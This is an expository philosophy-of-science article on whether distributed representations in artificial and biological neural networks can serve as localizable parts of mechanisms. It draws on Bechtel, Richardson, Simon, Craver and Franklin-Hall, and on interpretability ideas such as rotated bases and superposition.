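# Distributed neural representations and the mechanist requirement of localizable parts

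## Mechanisms, parts and distributed representations

A distributed neural representation is a pattern of activity across many neurons that together carry a piece of information, while each neuron also takes part in other patterns. Artificial neural networks contain many such patterns, and neuroscientists look for them in brains. These patterns fit awkwardly with mechanistic explanation, in which scientists explain what a system does by identifying its parts, what each part does and, usually, where each part is. The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson named the main steps of this procedure decomposition and localization. When a network carries information in a pattern that belongs to no particular neuron, it is unclear what counts as a part and whether requiring a location still makes sense.

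### The heart as a mechanism

The heart pumps blood around the body in one direction. Mechanist philosophers call this pumping the phenomenon, meaning the behaviour of the whole system that needs explaining. The parts include four chambers with muscular walls, four valves, and a patch of pacemaker tissue. Each part performs an operation. The chambers contract, the valves open and shut, and the pacemaker fires. The parts are also organized. The valves sit at the exits of the chambers and open only one way, and the electrical signal pauses briefly so that the upper chambers empty before the lower ones squeeze. Without this organization, the same tissue would not pump blood. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of its grains however they are arranged, with a mantle clock, which works only if its pieces fit together in the right places and move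 in the right order.

A mechanism is a set of parts and operations organized so that together they produce or make up a phenomenon. This is close to the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), which requires the activities and interactions of the parts to be "responsible for" the phenomenon. The phenomenon also determines what counts as part of the mechanism. A surgical clip left in the heart wall is inside the heart, but it is not part of the pumping mechanism because it does no pumping.

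"Responsible for" covers two relations. Adrenaline causes the heart to beat faster, since it reaches the heart before the beat speeds up. The squeezing of the lower chambers happens while the heart pumps and is part of the pumping, a relation philosophers call constitution. The Open Encyclopedia distinguishes the corresponding questions with an example from psychology. The question of how children develop the ability to recall episodes from their lives is about a causal history, while the question of how people encode such episodes calls for a constitutive explanation, which describes the working parts inside the system.

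The parts of a heart are easy to locate, and an anatomist can point to each valve. The standard diagram of a mechanism, reproduced in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, shows the parts spatially contained within the whole. The same entry gives a second diagram, which it treats as interchangeable with the first, showing a mechanism as a process that runs from inputs to outputs, where the entities need not be clearly localized or spatially separate from one another. The minimal definition of a mechanism has no requirement about whether the entities are localized or spatially separate.

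### A layer of neurons as a space

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, usually called neurons, arranged in successive layers. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output on. Training adjusts the weights. For each input, a layer of 1,000 neurons produces a list of 1,000 numbers, called its activation vector.

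That list can be treated as a point in a space. With two neurons, the space can be drawn on graph paper, with the activity of neuron 1 running across the page and the activity of neuron 2 running up it. An input that produces activities of 3 and 4 corresponds to the point three squares across and four up. Each of these two directions is an axis, and together they form a basis, a set of axes that can describe every point. The basis with one axis per neuron is called the neuron basis.

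One can also describe the page with different axes by leaving the points where they are and turning the grid beneath them. Every point then gets new coordinates, but all distances and angles stay the same. Such a change to new perpendicular axes is a rotation. An orthogonal matrix *R* turns the old list of numbers *h* into a new list *y* = *Rh*, and its transpose turns *y* back into *h*, so no information is lost. A subspace is a line through the origin of the page or, in a larger layer, also a plane or a higher-dimensional flat through the origin. The axis of a single neuron is one such line, but there are infinitely many others, and most of them are slanted relative to every neuron's axis.

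*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and computes whether both are true. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to give the activities of two hidden neurons. The network then adds those activities, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. The table shows the activities for all four inputs, along with the coordinates of the same points after rotating the axes by 20 degrees.

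| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Turned axis 1 | Turned axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1 | 1 |

The network gets every case right, since only the last row gives a sum above 1.8. But each neuron's activity depends on both inputs, so neither neuron represents just one of them. On the rotated axes, the first coordinate (cos 20° times the activity of neuron 1 plus sin 20° times that of neuron 2) equals the first input exactly, and the second coordinate equals the second input. The rotation changes the axes on which an observer reads the network, but not the network itself. This makes the method attractive, but it also causes much of the philosophical trouble with it.

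### Local and distributed coding

The simplest way for a network to represent things is to give each thing its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation (later writers often say localist). A well-known example is McClelland's model of two fictional gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) work through it in detail in *Connectionism and the Mind*. Each of the 27 gang members has his own unit, which is connected to units for his name, age, occupation and so on. One can therefore point to the unit that represents a given man.

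In a distributed representation, as Hinton and colleagues define it, each entity corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit helps to represent many entities. They favor the scheme partly because it is efficient. For example, a network might need to record the position of a dot on a plane. A local scheme divides the plane into small squares with one unit for each, and its accuracy along a line grows only with the square root of the number of units. Coarse coding instead gives each unit a large circular zone that overlaps many others. A unit is active whenever the dot falls in its zone, so the dot must lie where the zones of all the active units overlap. The pattern changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and a moving dot crosses more edges when the zones are larger. For *n* units with zones of radius *r*, accuracy is proportional to *nr* on a plane and to *nr*<sup>*k*−1</sup>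 in a space of *k* dimensions. Doubling the radius in six dimensions thus makes the code 32 times as accurate, although each unit alone locates the dot less precisely. The gain depends on the dots being sparse, because the units cannot distinguish one arrangement of many crowded dots from another.

In a distributed network, different memories are different patterns of activity over the same units, and the network stores a new memory by slightly altering a great many connections. Since each connection helps to store many patterns, Hinton and colleagues conclude that nobody can point to where the network stores a particular memory. An inactive pattern does not exist anywhere; the connections only make it possible to re-create it.

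Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart thought distributed representations were compatible with the evidence that different regions of the brain do different jobs. They described the representations they proposed as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". To represent the fact that chimpanzees like onions, for instance, a network might use one module for whoever does the liking and another for whatever they like. Each role then has its own location, but the pattern for chimpanzees has no separate location within its module. Mechanists can therefore localize the modules but may be unable to localize the individual representations within them.

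The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky added a geometric account in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", a chapter of the collection on parallel distributed processing (PDP) that Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) edited. According to Geiger and colleagues, Smolensky identified distributed representations with patterns that combine the activities of many units, and suggested that their structure can become readable on axes that do not line up with individual neurons. The 20-degree network is a small example of this.

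A later paper, Smolensky (1988), complicates the treatment of such patterns as parts. Individual units interact by simple, exact equations, but the patterns that correspond to concepts interact in complicated ways that an analyst can typically compute only approximately. On this view, a description of a network's intuitive processing in terms of concepts will generally be incomplete, informal or imprecise, and only the description in terms of units will be exact.

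### Neurons with several roles

Researchers who study the internals of trained networks have met the same obstacle in practice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) notes that the obvious components of a network, such as neurons, often fail to match any single meaningful role. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties of the input is called polysemantic. Properties that the network encodes and uses, such as a vertical edge or the language of a sentence, are usually called features.

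Neurons can become polysemantic in two ways, and rotating the axes fully separates the features in only one of them. The 20-degree network is an example of the first. It has two features and two dimensions, and the features lie at an angle to the neurons, so a rotation can align each feature with its own axis. The second is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. Many researchers hold this hypothesis, and as Williams and colleagues describe it, the features lie along directions that are almost, but not exactly, perpendicular. No rotation can then give each feature its own perpendicular axis, because there are more features than axes.

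Two neurons are again enough to show how superposition works. Their activity can represent three features as arrows of length 1 from the origin, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present, the reading along its own arrow is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5, which a later neuron can discard by ignoring negative numbers. When two are present, each of them reads 0.5, which is still recognisable. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the layer is in the same state as when no features are present. Superposition therefore works well only if few features occur together, much as coarse coding works well only if the dots are sparse. A large layer can hold a great many features with little interference, because in a space of 1,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random usually lie within a few degrees of a right angle.

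### Three senses of "located"

People who say that a network's representation of something is "located" somewhere may mean quite different things. The simplest meaning is that it has a place in physical space, as heart valves and the neurons in a brain do. In a comparison of the cerebral cortex with the artificial networks of the time, Smolensky lists neurons as located in space and network units as having no spatial location. The computer that runs a network does store its numbers in physical memory, but it could move them to other addresses without changing what the network computes.

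A representation can instead be located in a specific set of neurons, such as neurons 12, 40 and 71 of the fifth layer. This location is a position in the wiring diagram, so it exists in an artificial network even if the physical positions of the units don't matter. In the Jets and Sharks network, the representation of each gang member is located this way.

Lastly, a representation may be located in a subspace of a layer's activity. Geiger and colleagues use "localizes" in this sense when they write that their rotation "localizes" the information about each input in a separate dimension. The axes of a set of neurons span a subspace, so location in a set of neurons is a special case of location in a subspace. Some subspaces, however, are not spanned by the axes of any set of neurons. In the 20-degree network, the two inputs occupy different lines, but each line involves both neurons. Someone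 who could only name sets of neurons would have to locate both inputs in "neurons 1 and 2" and would miss the distinction that the rotation reveals.

Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, finds such subspaces in trained networks by matching each one to a variable in a simple algorithm. This leaves mechanists to ask whether such a subspace is part of a mechanism, as a valve is part of the heart. They must also ask whether whatever constitutes a phenomenon must have a location and, if so, in which of these senses. Answering one question does not settle the other. Even if constitution requires no location, a given subspace could fail to be a part, for instance because the network doesn't use it. If constitution requires a location in physical space, a slanted subspace is hard to count as a constituent, however well it predicts what the network does. Its only possible location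 is the region that all its neurons occupy together, and other subspaces could be assigned that region equally well.

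## Decomposition and localization as research heuristics

The demand that parts be localizable entered the philosophy of mechanisms as advice about how to do research. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993, reissued in 2010), Bechtel and Richardson trace how cell biologists, geneticists and neuroscientists move from a first guess about a system to an account of its mechanism, and identify two strategies. Decomposition divides a system into simpler operations or components, and localization assigns each operation to a component. Bechtel and Richardson call both strategies heuristics, a term they take from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who thought of research as a search among more possible answers than anyone could check. A heuristic shortens the search by assuming something about the subject. Ylikoski explains in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* that this makes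 heuristics both fallible and systematically biased, so the errors follow a pattern where the assumption is false. How well decomposition and localization work for distributed representations therefore depends largely on what the two heuristics assume.

### The procedure

Researchers begin with a phenomenon and a system they think is responsible for it, and they may be wrong about either. Nineteenth-century physiologists, for example, disagreed over whether animals burn their food in the lungs, the blood or the tissues. Until they settled this, they did not know which system to decompose.

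In functional decomposition, researchers divide a capacity into simpler operations that would together amount to the capacity if performed in the right order. In structural decomposition, they use stains, electrodes or chemical separation to divide the system into physical components. Localization links the two with the hypothesis that a particular component performs a particular operation.

Zednik's *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation* illustrates the procedure with edge detection in vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, and sorted the cells into types by the patterns of light that made them fire. They had found components but had not shown what each contributed to finding an edge. In 1980, David Marr and Ellen Hildreth started from the task of finding edges. An edge is a place where brightness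 changes steeply, so a system can find edges by blurring the image slightly and then computing the second derivative of brightness, which passes through zero where the change is steepest. Marr and Hildreth then showed that two neighbouring cells of one of Hubel and Wiesel's types, with opposite response patterns, could together detect one such zero-crossing, and an array of these pairs could detect an edge.

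When the operations and the components do not match, as often happens, researchers may have divided the capacity wrongly or not finely enough, and they try again. If they keep failing, they may have to reconsider the phenomenon itself. Ylikoski mentions a proposal that "the visual system" is a collection of fairly independent modules rather than a single system, and that most of these modules guide quick actions and contribute nothing to conscious sight. If so, researchers looking for the components of a single visual system had misidentified the phenomenon.

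### Direct and complex localization

The simplest hypothesis, which Bechtel and Richardson call direct localization, assigns the whole capacity to one component. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel 1997) gives the example of Paul Broca, who in 1861 attributed articulate speech to an area in the frontal cortex. Even a correct direct localization explains little, because it identifies which component produces the capacity but not how. In complex localization, researchers first divide the capacity into operations and then assign these to different components, as Carl Wernicke did in 1874 when he distinguished several language tasks and placed them in different areas. If researchers then discover that later components act back on earlier ones, they have what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system.

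The book's history of fermentation illustrates all of these. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner ground up yeast, pressed out the juice, and found that the juice still turned sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide although it contained no living cells. He credited a single enzyme, zymase, which was a direct localization. Arthur Harden and William Young soon filtered the juice into two fractions and found that neither fermented sugar alone, but the two together did. They also found that adding phosphate sped up the reaction and that the phosphate ended up attached to sugar. These results were hard to explain if one enzyme did everything in one step.

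Chemists therefore divided fermentation into a chain of reactions and looked for an enzyme for each. Carl Neuberg's scheme of 1913 ran from sugar through methylglyoxal, pyruvic acid and acetaldehyde to alcohol. Methylglyoxal later turned out not to be part of the chain, but chemists kept the general approach. By the end of the 1930s the scheme included loops. Yeast uses two molecules of ATP, a carrier of phosphate, to start breaking down each molecule of sugar, and later reactions make four. Another carrier picks up hydrogen midway and gives it up in the last step, so it can then pick up more. The early reactions depend on the late ones, and a chemist who studied the enzymes only one at a time would not learn why the process keeps going.

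Localization in this case meant assigning a reaction to a kind of molecule, an enzyme, rather than to a place. The enzymes float in solution, and Buchner's juice no longer has the internal layout of a cell. Ylikoski makes a similar point about the brain. Complex localization does not require one continuous region for each operation, and a region may contribute to several functions. But it presupposes that researchers can study the components separately and make sense of what each does in isolation. Enzymes meet this condition well because a chemist can purify one and watch it work in a test tube. A distributed pattern is much harder to isolate because it shares its neurons with other patterns.

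### Near decomposability

This condition assumes what Simon called near decomposability. In a fully decomposable system the components do not affect one another, and the whole is merely a collection. In a nearly decomposable system they interact, but weakly compared with the interactions inside each component. Bechtel's *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* quotes Simon's definition, under which each component's behaviour is almost independent of the others in the short run and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run.

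Simon's illustration is a building with good insulation between its rooms. The air in each room soon reaches an even temperature, almost regardless of the rooms next door. Over many hours, heat leaks through the walls and the whole building evens out. Because heat moves so slowly between rooms, the calculation can be split into smaller ones. One can predict the short-run changes in a room from the temperatures inside it alone, and the slow changes from each room's average temperature.

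Simon had two reasons for expecting such systems to be common in nature. One is that they are easier to build. In his example, two watchmakers each assemble watches of 1,000 pieces, with a 1 percent chance at every step that an interruption makes the unfinished assembly fall apart. The watchmaker who works straight through finishes with a probability of 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 44 times in a million attempts. The other builds stable units of ten pieces, then joins ten of those, and so on, and completes a given unit with a probability of 0.99<sup>10</sup>, about 90 percent. Simon argued that evolution would favour the second method. Bechtel doubts that this describes biology well. Evolution more often duplicates an existing part and lets the copies specialize, and even when separate organisms merge, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their host cells, they become less separable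 over time.

Simon's other reason is that we might be largely unable to understand complex systems that are not nearly decomposable, because we could not keep track of all their interactions. Bechtel and Richardson accept this limit on human investigators, which explains why they tie near decomposability to a research strategy. Scientists assume that a system is nearly decomposable because they would not otherwise know how to begin studying it, but the assumption may be false.

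Whether a system is nearly decomposable depends partly on what one counts as its components. If the components are neurons, many artificial networks look like poor candidates, because when every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, no group of neurons is insulated from the rest. Other components may be easier to separate. In the 20-degree network of the previous section, the two neurons mix the inputs, but the turned axes separate them. An observer has to choose these axes, whereas the rooms in Simon's building are already there.

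### Networks in chapter 9 of *Discovering Complexity*

In chapter 9, Bechtel and Richardson discuss systems that resist their two heuristics. Their examples are the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson's account of the nervous system, models of gene regulation, and the parallel distributed processing networks that Rumelhart and McClelland's collection had popularized. No unit in such a network performs what a psychologist would recognize as a step in recalling a name or reading a word. The network's abilities come more from its organization than from any unit's distinctive contribution.

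Bechtel and Richardson still allow for mechanistic explanations of these networks, and they title the chapter's closing section "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization". The word "functional" matters because researchers can divide an artificial network into structural components more completely than they can divide any brain, since they know every unit, every weight and each unit's equation. They lack a division of the task that matches those components. An explanation that follows the activity from unit to unit is still about parts and their organization.

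*Discovering Complexity* treats localization as a fallible strategy. In the opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, Bechtel and Richardson write that their strategy is "only one among many and is not well suited for all cases", and that failures of localization can be as revealing as successes. If localization were a condition on being a mechanism, a failure would show only that there was no mechanism to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise presents the book as a model of scientific discovery.

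Zednik reads the book differently. He takes Bechtel and Richardson to place a system outside mechanistic explanation once the interactions between its components are as strong as those within them. That is hard to reconcile with the title they gave the end of chapter 9. But Bechtel's later wording is stricter. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, a model counts as mechanistic because it identifies components and assigns them specific tasks. A distributed network in which no component has a specific task would not fit such a model, and critics of mechanism have taken the stricter wording as the official doctrine.

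### The case from systems neuroscience

Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, but that systems neuroscience, which studies how large numbers of neurons or brain regions work together, contains explanations that violate both. They conclude that mechanists must stretch their account to include explanations in which localization or decomposition fails, or admit that biology contains non-mechanistic explanations. Silberstein and Chemero were answering David Kaplan, Carl Craver and Bechtel, who had argued that biology has no viable alternative to mechanistic explanation.

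Small-world networks have properties that cannot be localized in their parts. Systems neuroscientists often describe the brain as a graph, with regions or neurons as points and connections as lines, and measure its clustering coefficient and characteristic path length. The clustering coefficient is the share of possible connections among a point's neighbours that exist. The characteristic path length is the average number of steps on the shortest route between two points. A regular lattice has high clustering but long paths, while a random graph has short paths but little clustering. The mathematicians Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz found that rewiring a small percentage of a lattice's connections at random greatly shortens the paths but leaves the clustering high, which produces a small-world network. Oscillators linked in this way synchronize almost as quickly as if each were connected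 to every other. If a neuroscientist explains the synchronization of distant brain areas by the short paths between them, the explanation cites a property of the whole graph rather than of any one region.

A mechanist can answer that the idea of a mechanism always included how its parts are organized, as in the heart. Small-world networks therefore count against mechanism only if every explanatory property must belong to a part, which few mechanists would accept. Cases in which the parts have no stable operations are a bigger problem for mechanism.

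Silberstein developed the argument further in a follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*. Mechanists who insist on localization and decomposition must concede that these strategies fail for many complex biological systems, but if they stop insisting, their view may become so broad that it no longer differs from the claim that scientists look for causes. Silberstein held that mechanistic explanation was distinctive because it was constitutive. The second objection is the stronger one, but it assumes that giving up localization means giving up constitution as well. A mechanist who thinks a phenomenon can have constituents without assignable locations would reject that assumption.

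### Other heuristics, and parts that change with their surroundings

Zednik replies that researchers have other ways of discovering mechanisms. His example is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which finds the source of a chemical by sweeping its head from side to side as it moves. Biologists have mapped its 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections, but the map alone does not explain the behaviour. Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery simulated a worm's body, gave it a small circuit of sensory and motor neurons, and used an evolutionary algorithm to select the circuits that steered best. The 77 successful circuits had different connections, but all responded to a rising or falling concentration in the same basic way. Damage to the simulated circuit changed the steering much as the corresponding damage does in real worms. The simulation thus suggested which operations to look for before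 anyone had assigned them to the worm's intermediate neurons.

To find the parts, Izquierdo and Randall Beer started from 274 neurons that might be relevant. They kept only the sensory and motor neurons that earlier experiments had tied to the behaviour, and then removed weakly connected neurons and long routes between the rest. The few intermediate neurons that remained were consistent with the results of experiments in which biologists had destroyed individual cells.

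Zednik's examples show that scientists can find a mechanism without starting from decomposition and localization. They are weaker evidence that a mechanism can lack localizable parts. As Zednik notes, pruning presupposes that someone has already divided the system into components, and in the worm those components are neurons with known positions.

Beer evolved a simulated agent that moves sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, scanning each object from side to side before it settles. The neurons in its network interact densely with one another and, through the agent's movements, with the environment, so the system is non-decomposable by Simon's standard. Beer nevertheless explained the scanning by treating the environment as one component and the brain and body together as another, and describing mathematically how each constrains the other. A system that is non-decomposable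 at the level of neurons can therefore still be divided at a coarser level. However, Beer's explanation assigns no operation to anything smaller than the whole brain.

Bechtel replies by keeping localization but changing what is to be localized. He accepts that brain regions are active without any input and constantly influence one another. Recordings, lesions and electrical stimulation all indicate that the visual area MT contributes to detecting motion. But what MT does at a given moment also depends on other regions, including the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. When neurons in the thalamus oscillate at 10 cycles a second, they pass information to and from the cortex; at 6 cycles a second, they draw cortical neurons into rhythms associated with drowsiness and sleep. Bechtel concludes that "MT detects motion" is a first approximation, which researchers should refine with equations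 for how the rest of the brain modulates MT.

This is a large concession, because the procedure began by assuming that each component makes sense in isolation, and Bechtel now describes both parts and operations by their relations to a larger active system. He can reasonably insist that the parts are still there. Daniel Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* defends the same position by rejecting what it calls holist inferences, which conclude that functional decomposition fails because parts are sensitive to context. If a region performs different operations in different contexts, researchers can decompose the system relative to each context.

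Bechtel also warns against deciding in advance which operations to look for. His example is James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A programmer would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed and calculate a correction. In Watt's device, weighted arms swing outward as the engine speeds up, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. Each part does something, but none compares the actual speed with the desired one. Researchers who looked only for that comparison would wrongly conclude that the device had no working parts.

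These replies help mechanists account for regions that interact strongly or change function. They help less with distributed representations, which share neurons and connections with one another.

### Beliefs without separate states

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made this the basis of an argument about the mind in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. According to Ramsey, Stich and Garon, it treats beliefs as functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one belief while keeping the others, and one belief can cause an action while another plays no part. For example, someone may have two reasons to go to the office, to read e-mail and to speak to an assistant, but go one morning only because of the e-mail.

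Ramsey, Stich and Garon compared folk psychology's picture of belief with a small network of 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as strings of zeros and ones and trained the network to answer whether each was true. They then trained another network on the same propositions plus one more. The second network learned the additional proposition, but its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and it had no separate part that the first one lacked. They argued that because each weight helps to store many propositions, it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs' fur, as opposed to the rest, caused a particular answer. If human memory worked like this, there would be no beliefs of the kind folk psychology describes.

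The conclusion is conditional, and one can defend folk psychology against it without finding discrete states in the network. Frances Egan does this in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995). Egan grants that active units, and patterns over them, have no natural interpretation in terms of beliefs, but denies that everyday talk of belief commits anyone to a particular internal architecture. This argument may save beliefs, but it doesn't identify the parts that a mechanist needs.

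In a 1994 reply, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel challenged the argument about causes. They argued that Ramsey, Stich and Garon assumed that if the units and connections behind one representation are causally active, then every representation they encode is active too, and they gave a concrete counterexample. The 20-degree network is a small example of a similar point. If the second input stays at 1 and the first changes from 0 to 1, the activities of both neurons change, their sum rises from about 0.60 to 1.88, and the answer switches from "false" to "true". But only the first coordinate on the turned axes changes, so one can tell which of the two represented inputs made the difference even though they share all their neurons.

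The example concerns activity that lasts only as long as the input, whereas Ramsey, Stich and Garon were mainly concerned with information that a network keeps in its weights when nothing is active. The causes are harder to separate for stored information, and rotating one layer's activity does not separate them. Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that networks like theirs might contain some undiscovered encoding with functionally discrete states, but they did not think the mere possibility counted for much.

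## What makes something a part of a mechanism

If researchers found such an encoding in a network, they would still need a standard for deciding whether its states were working parts of the network. One can divide any object in endlessly many ways, and most of the pieces don't help explain what it does. For example, one could cut a neuron into quarters and accurately describe how each quarter affects the others, but no neuroscientist would call the quarters parts of the mechanism by which the neuron fires. Mechanists have therefore proposed criteria to separate genuine parts, which they often call components, from arbitrary pieces.

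### Craver's criteria

The best-known list is in Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Craver developed most of it in a slightly earlier paper, *When mechanistic models explain*, which examines the history of research on the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a neuron.

In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce this pulse in detail. During the pulse, sodium ions briefly flow in through the neuron's membrane. In the equations, the membrane's permeability to sodium is its maximum value multiplied by *m*<sup>3</sup>*h*, where *m* and *h* are numbers between 0 and 1 that change with voltage and time. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured sodium crossing only where three "activation" particles have moved to the inner side of the membrane and no "inactivation" particle blocks the way. If each activation particle is in position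 with probability *m*, and the way is clear with probability *h*, then all these conditions are met with probability *m*<sup>3</sup>*h*. When *m* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.6, for example, the permeability is 7.5 percent of its maximum.

Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predict the nerve pulse very well, but the particles they proposed do not exist. They warned that equations of a very different form would probably have fitted their data equally well, so the fit was no evidence for the particles. Sodium passes through channels, which are proteins that form pores in the membrane. Some terms in the equations correspond to features of the channels, but Craver considers the match imperfect and accidental. Biophysicists at first distrusted channels too. At the Biophysical Society's annual meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first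 that it had no mechanistic implications.

Craver's criteria describe what biologists later learned about channels but never learned about activation particles. A genuine part has a "stable cluster of properties". A sodium channel's chemical structure, its response to voltage and its sensitivity to certain drugs reliably go together. Scientists can also detect a genuine part with several devices that work on independent principles. They have purified sodium channels, recorded the activity of single ones, and examined them with X-rays and electron microscopes. They can also use the part to change other things, as when they manipulate sodium channels to alter the voltage across the membrane. Finally, the part must be physiologically plausible, meaning it does not exist only under "highly contrived laboratory conditions" or in diseased tissue, unless those are the conditions scientists want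 to explain.

The earlier paper adds that a part must be relevant to the phenomenon. A neuron's DNA is stable and easy to detect, but it isn't part of the mechanism that gives the pulse its shape. Craver's test of relevance is mutual manipulability, which means that changing the part changes the phenomenon and vice versa. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, would replace this test with a different theory of constitution.

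The criterion of independent detection comes from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who described anything that meets it as robust. If two methods each give a false detection one time in ten, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong only one time in a hundred. This benefit disappears if both methods depend on the same mistaken assumption. Robustness is good evidence that something is there, but it might be a whole part, a piece of one, or several parts together.

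### Boundaries, interfaces and overlap

Craver's list does not include boundaries, although many parts of the body have conspicuous ones. Kaiser argues in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that natural boundaries such as skin, cell membranes and insect exoskeletons cannot mark off the components of a mechanism, because being inside such a boundary is neither sufficient nor necessary for being a component. A muscle fibre does many things besides contract, and much of what it contains plays no part in contraction. The mechanism of contraction also includes neurotransmitters outside the fibre's membrane, just as the mechanism by which a gecko clings to a wall includes things in the gecko's surroundings. Natural boundaries matter more for determining what is part of a cell or an animal, which depends on everything the cell or animal characteristically does rather than on a single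 phenomenon.

These examples also count against the condition that Craver combines with mutual manipulability, which is that a component must be contained within the system whose behaviour it helps to explain. Kaiser objects that this condition treats parthood as spatial inclusion, which overlooks mechanisms that cross boundaries and ignores when the component is active. But Kaiser keeps a weaker spatial condition, that the entities in a mechanism are material objects located in space and time, often with a characteristic boundary.

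John Haugeland, like Simon, looked for boundaries in how the pieces of a system interact. In *Having Thought* (1998), he described a component as a relatively self-contained portion of a system that interacts with the rest only through interfaces. An interface is a point of contact where the interaction is well defined, reliable and fairly simple. A loudspeaker is a component of a radio because the rest of the radio affects it almost entirely through a varying current in two wires. A cube of the same size sawn from the middle of the radio is not a component, because its faces cut across wires and circuit boards at arbitrary points, and everything that crosses them can't be described simply.

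Kaiser doubts that the strength of interactions can identify the components of a mechanism. Strengths are hard to compare, researchers have to choose a threshold to suit their purposes, and the criterion does not exclude background conditions or useless by-products. Haugeland's definition partly avoids the threshold problem because it depends on how simple an interaction is, although simplicity also comes in degrees. His definition does not exclude background conditions either. For example, a radio's power supply has a simple interface with the tuner but is not part of how the radio selects a station.

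Components may also be scattered, or share material with one another. According to Kaiser, Wimsatt held that researchers with different theoretical perspectives may divide a complex system along different boundaries. Anatomists, for example, divide the pancreas into a head, a body and a tail, while physiologists distinguish the tissue that makes digestive enzymes from the islets, about a million small clusters of cells that release insulin and other hormones. The islets are scattered through the whole organ, but physiologists can still treat them as one component in the control of blood sugar. Components overlap in the throat, which belongs to both the passage for air and the passage for food.

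Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver's *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011) suggests how mechanists could accommodate such cases. Psychologists often stop at functional decomposition, without identifying the structures that perform the functions. Piccinini and Craver regard such an analysis as a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone fills in those structures. The structures need not be compact or separate. A memory store could extend across many brain areas, or share neurons with another store. But if no structure performed a function, the explanation would still have a gap.

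### The carving problem

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that Craver's criteria do not exclude arbitrary pieces such as quarter-neurons. A quarter-neuron is physiologically plausible because it exists in healthy animals, and scientists can change other things by manipulating it. It is also as detectable as any genuine part. An electron microscope records roughly how electron density varies across a cell, and the scientist interpreting the image decides which regions to group together as a part. If the criterion instead requires detecting the part's properties with different devices, ordinary laboratory instruments can measure a quarter-neuron's properties too.

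Stability is a more promising criterion, but Franklin-Hall shows that it is hard to say how stable a part's properties must be. If a part needs only some stable properties, a quarter of a neuron counts as a part. If parts must be the pieces with the most stable properties, only the basic constituents of physics count. Mechanists do not want that result, because biologists' explanations include proteins that lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity and membranes that break up at the wrong pressure. A workable criterion would have to specify the range of conditions over which a part's properties must hold and justify that range.

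Craver's condition of relevance does not solve the problem either. Damage to a quarter of a neuron can change how the neuron fires, so the quarter is relevant to the firing.

*Good Parts and the Explanatory Mosaic of Science* (2022) replies that robust explanatory relations are what make a part good. Sodium channels might qualify because they help to explain nerve conduction, local anaesthesia and pufferfish poisoning, whereas scientists do not use quarter-neurons to explain anything. But if only relations that scientists already know about count, a newly discovered part will look no better than an arbitrary piece, as sodium channels might have in 1965.

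Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a way of dividing a system into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They reject the demand for a single correct decomposition and argue that different goals may call for different ones. On this view, quarter-neurons are bad parts because they are useless. Bechtel goes further, holding that scientists impose the boundaries of mechanisms on nature. Kaiser describes a realist reply, on which scientists choose the phenomenon, but the boundaries of its mechanism don't depend on their interests once they have specified it precisely. This reply may settle which things are relevant to the phenomenon, but it does not provide a rule for dividing those things into parts, which is what Franklin-Hall finds missing.

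### Components in artificial networks

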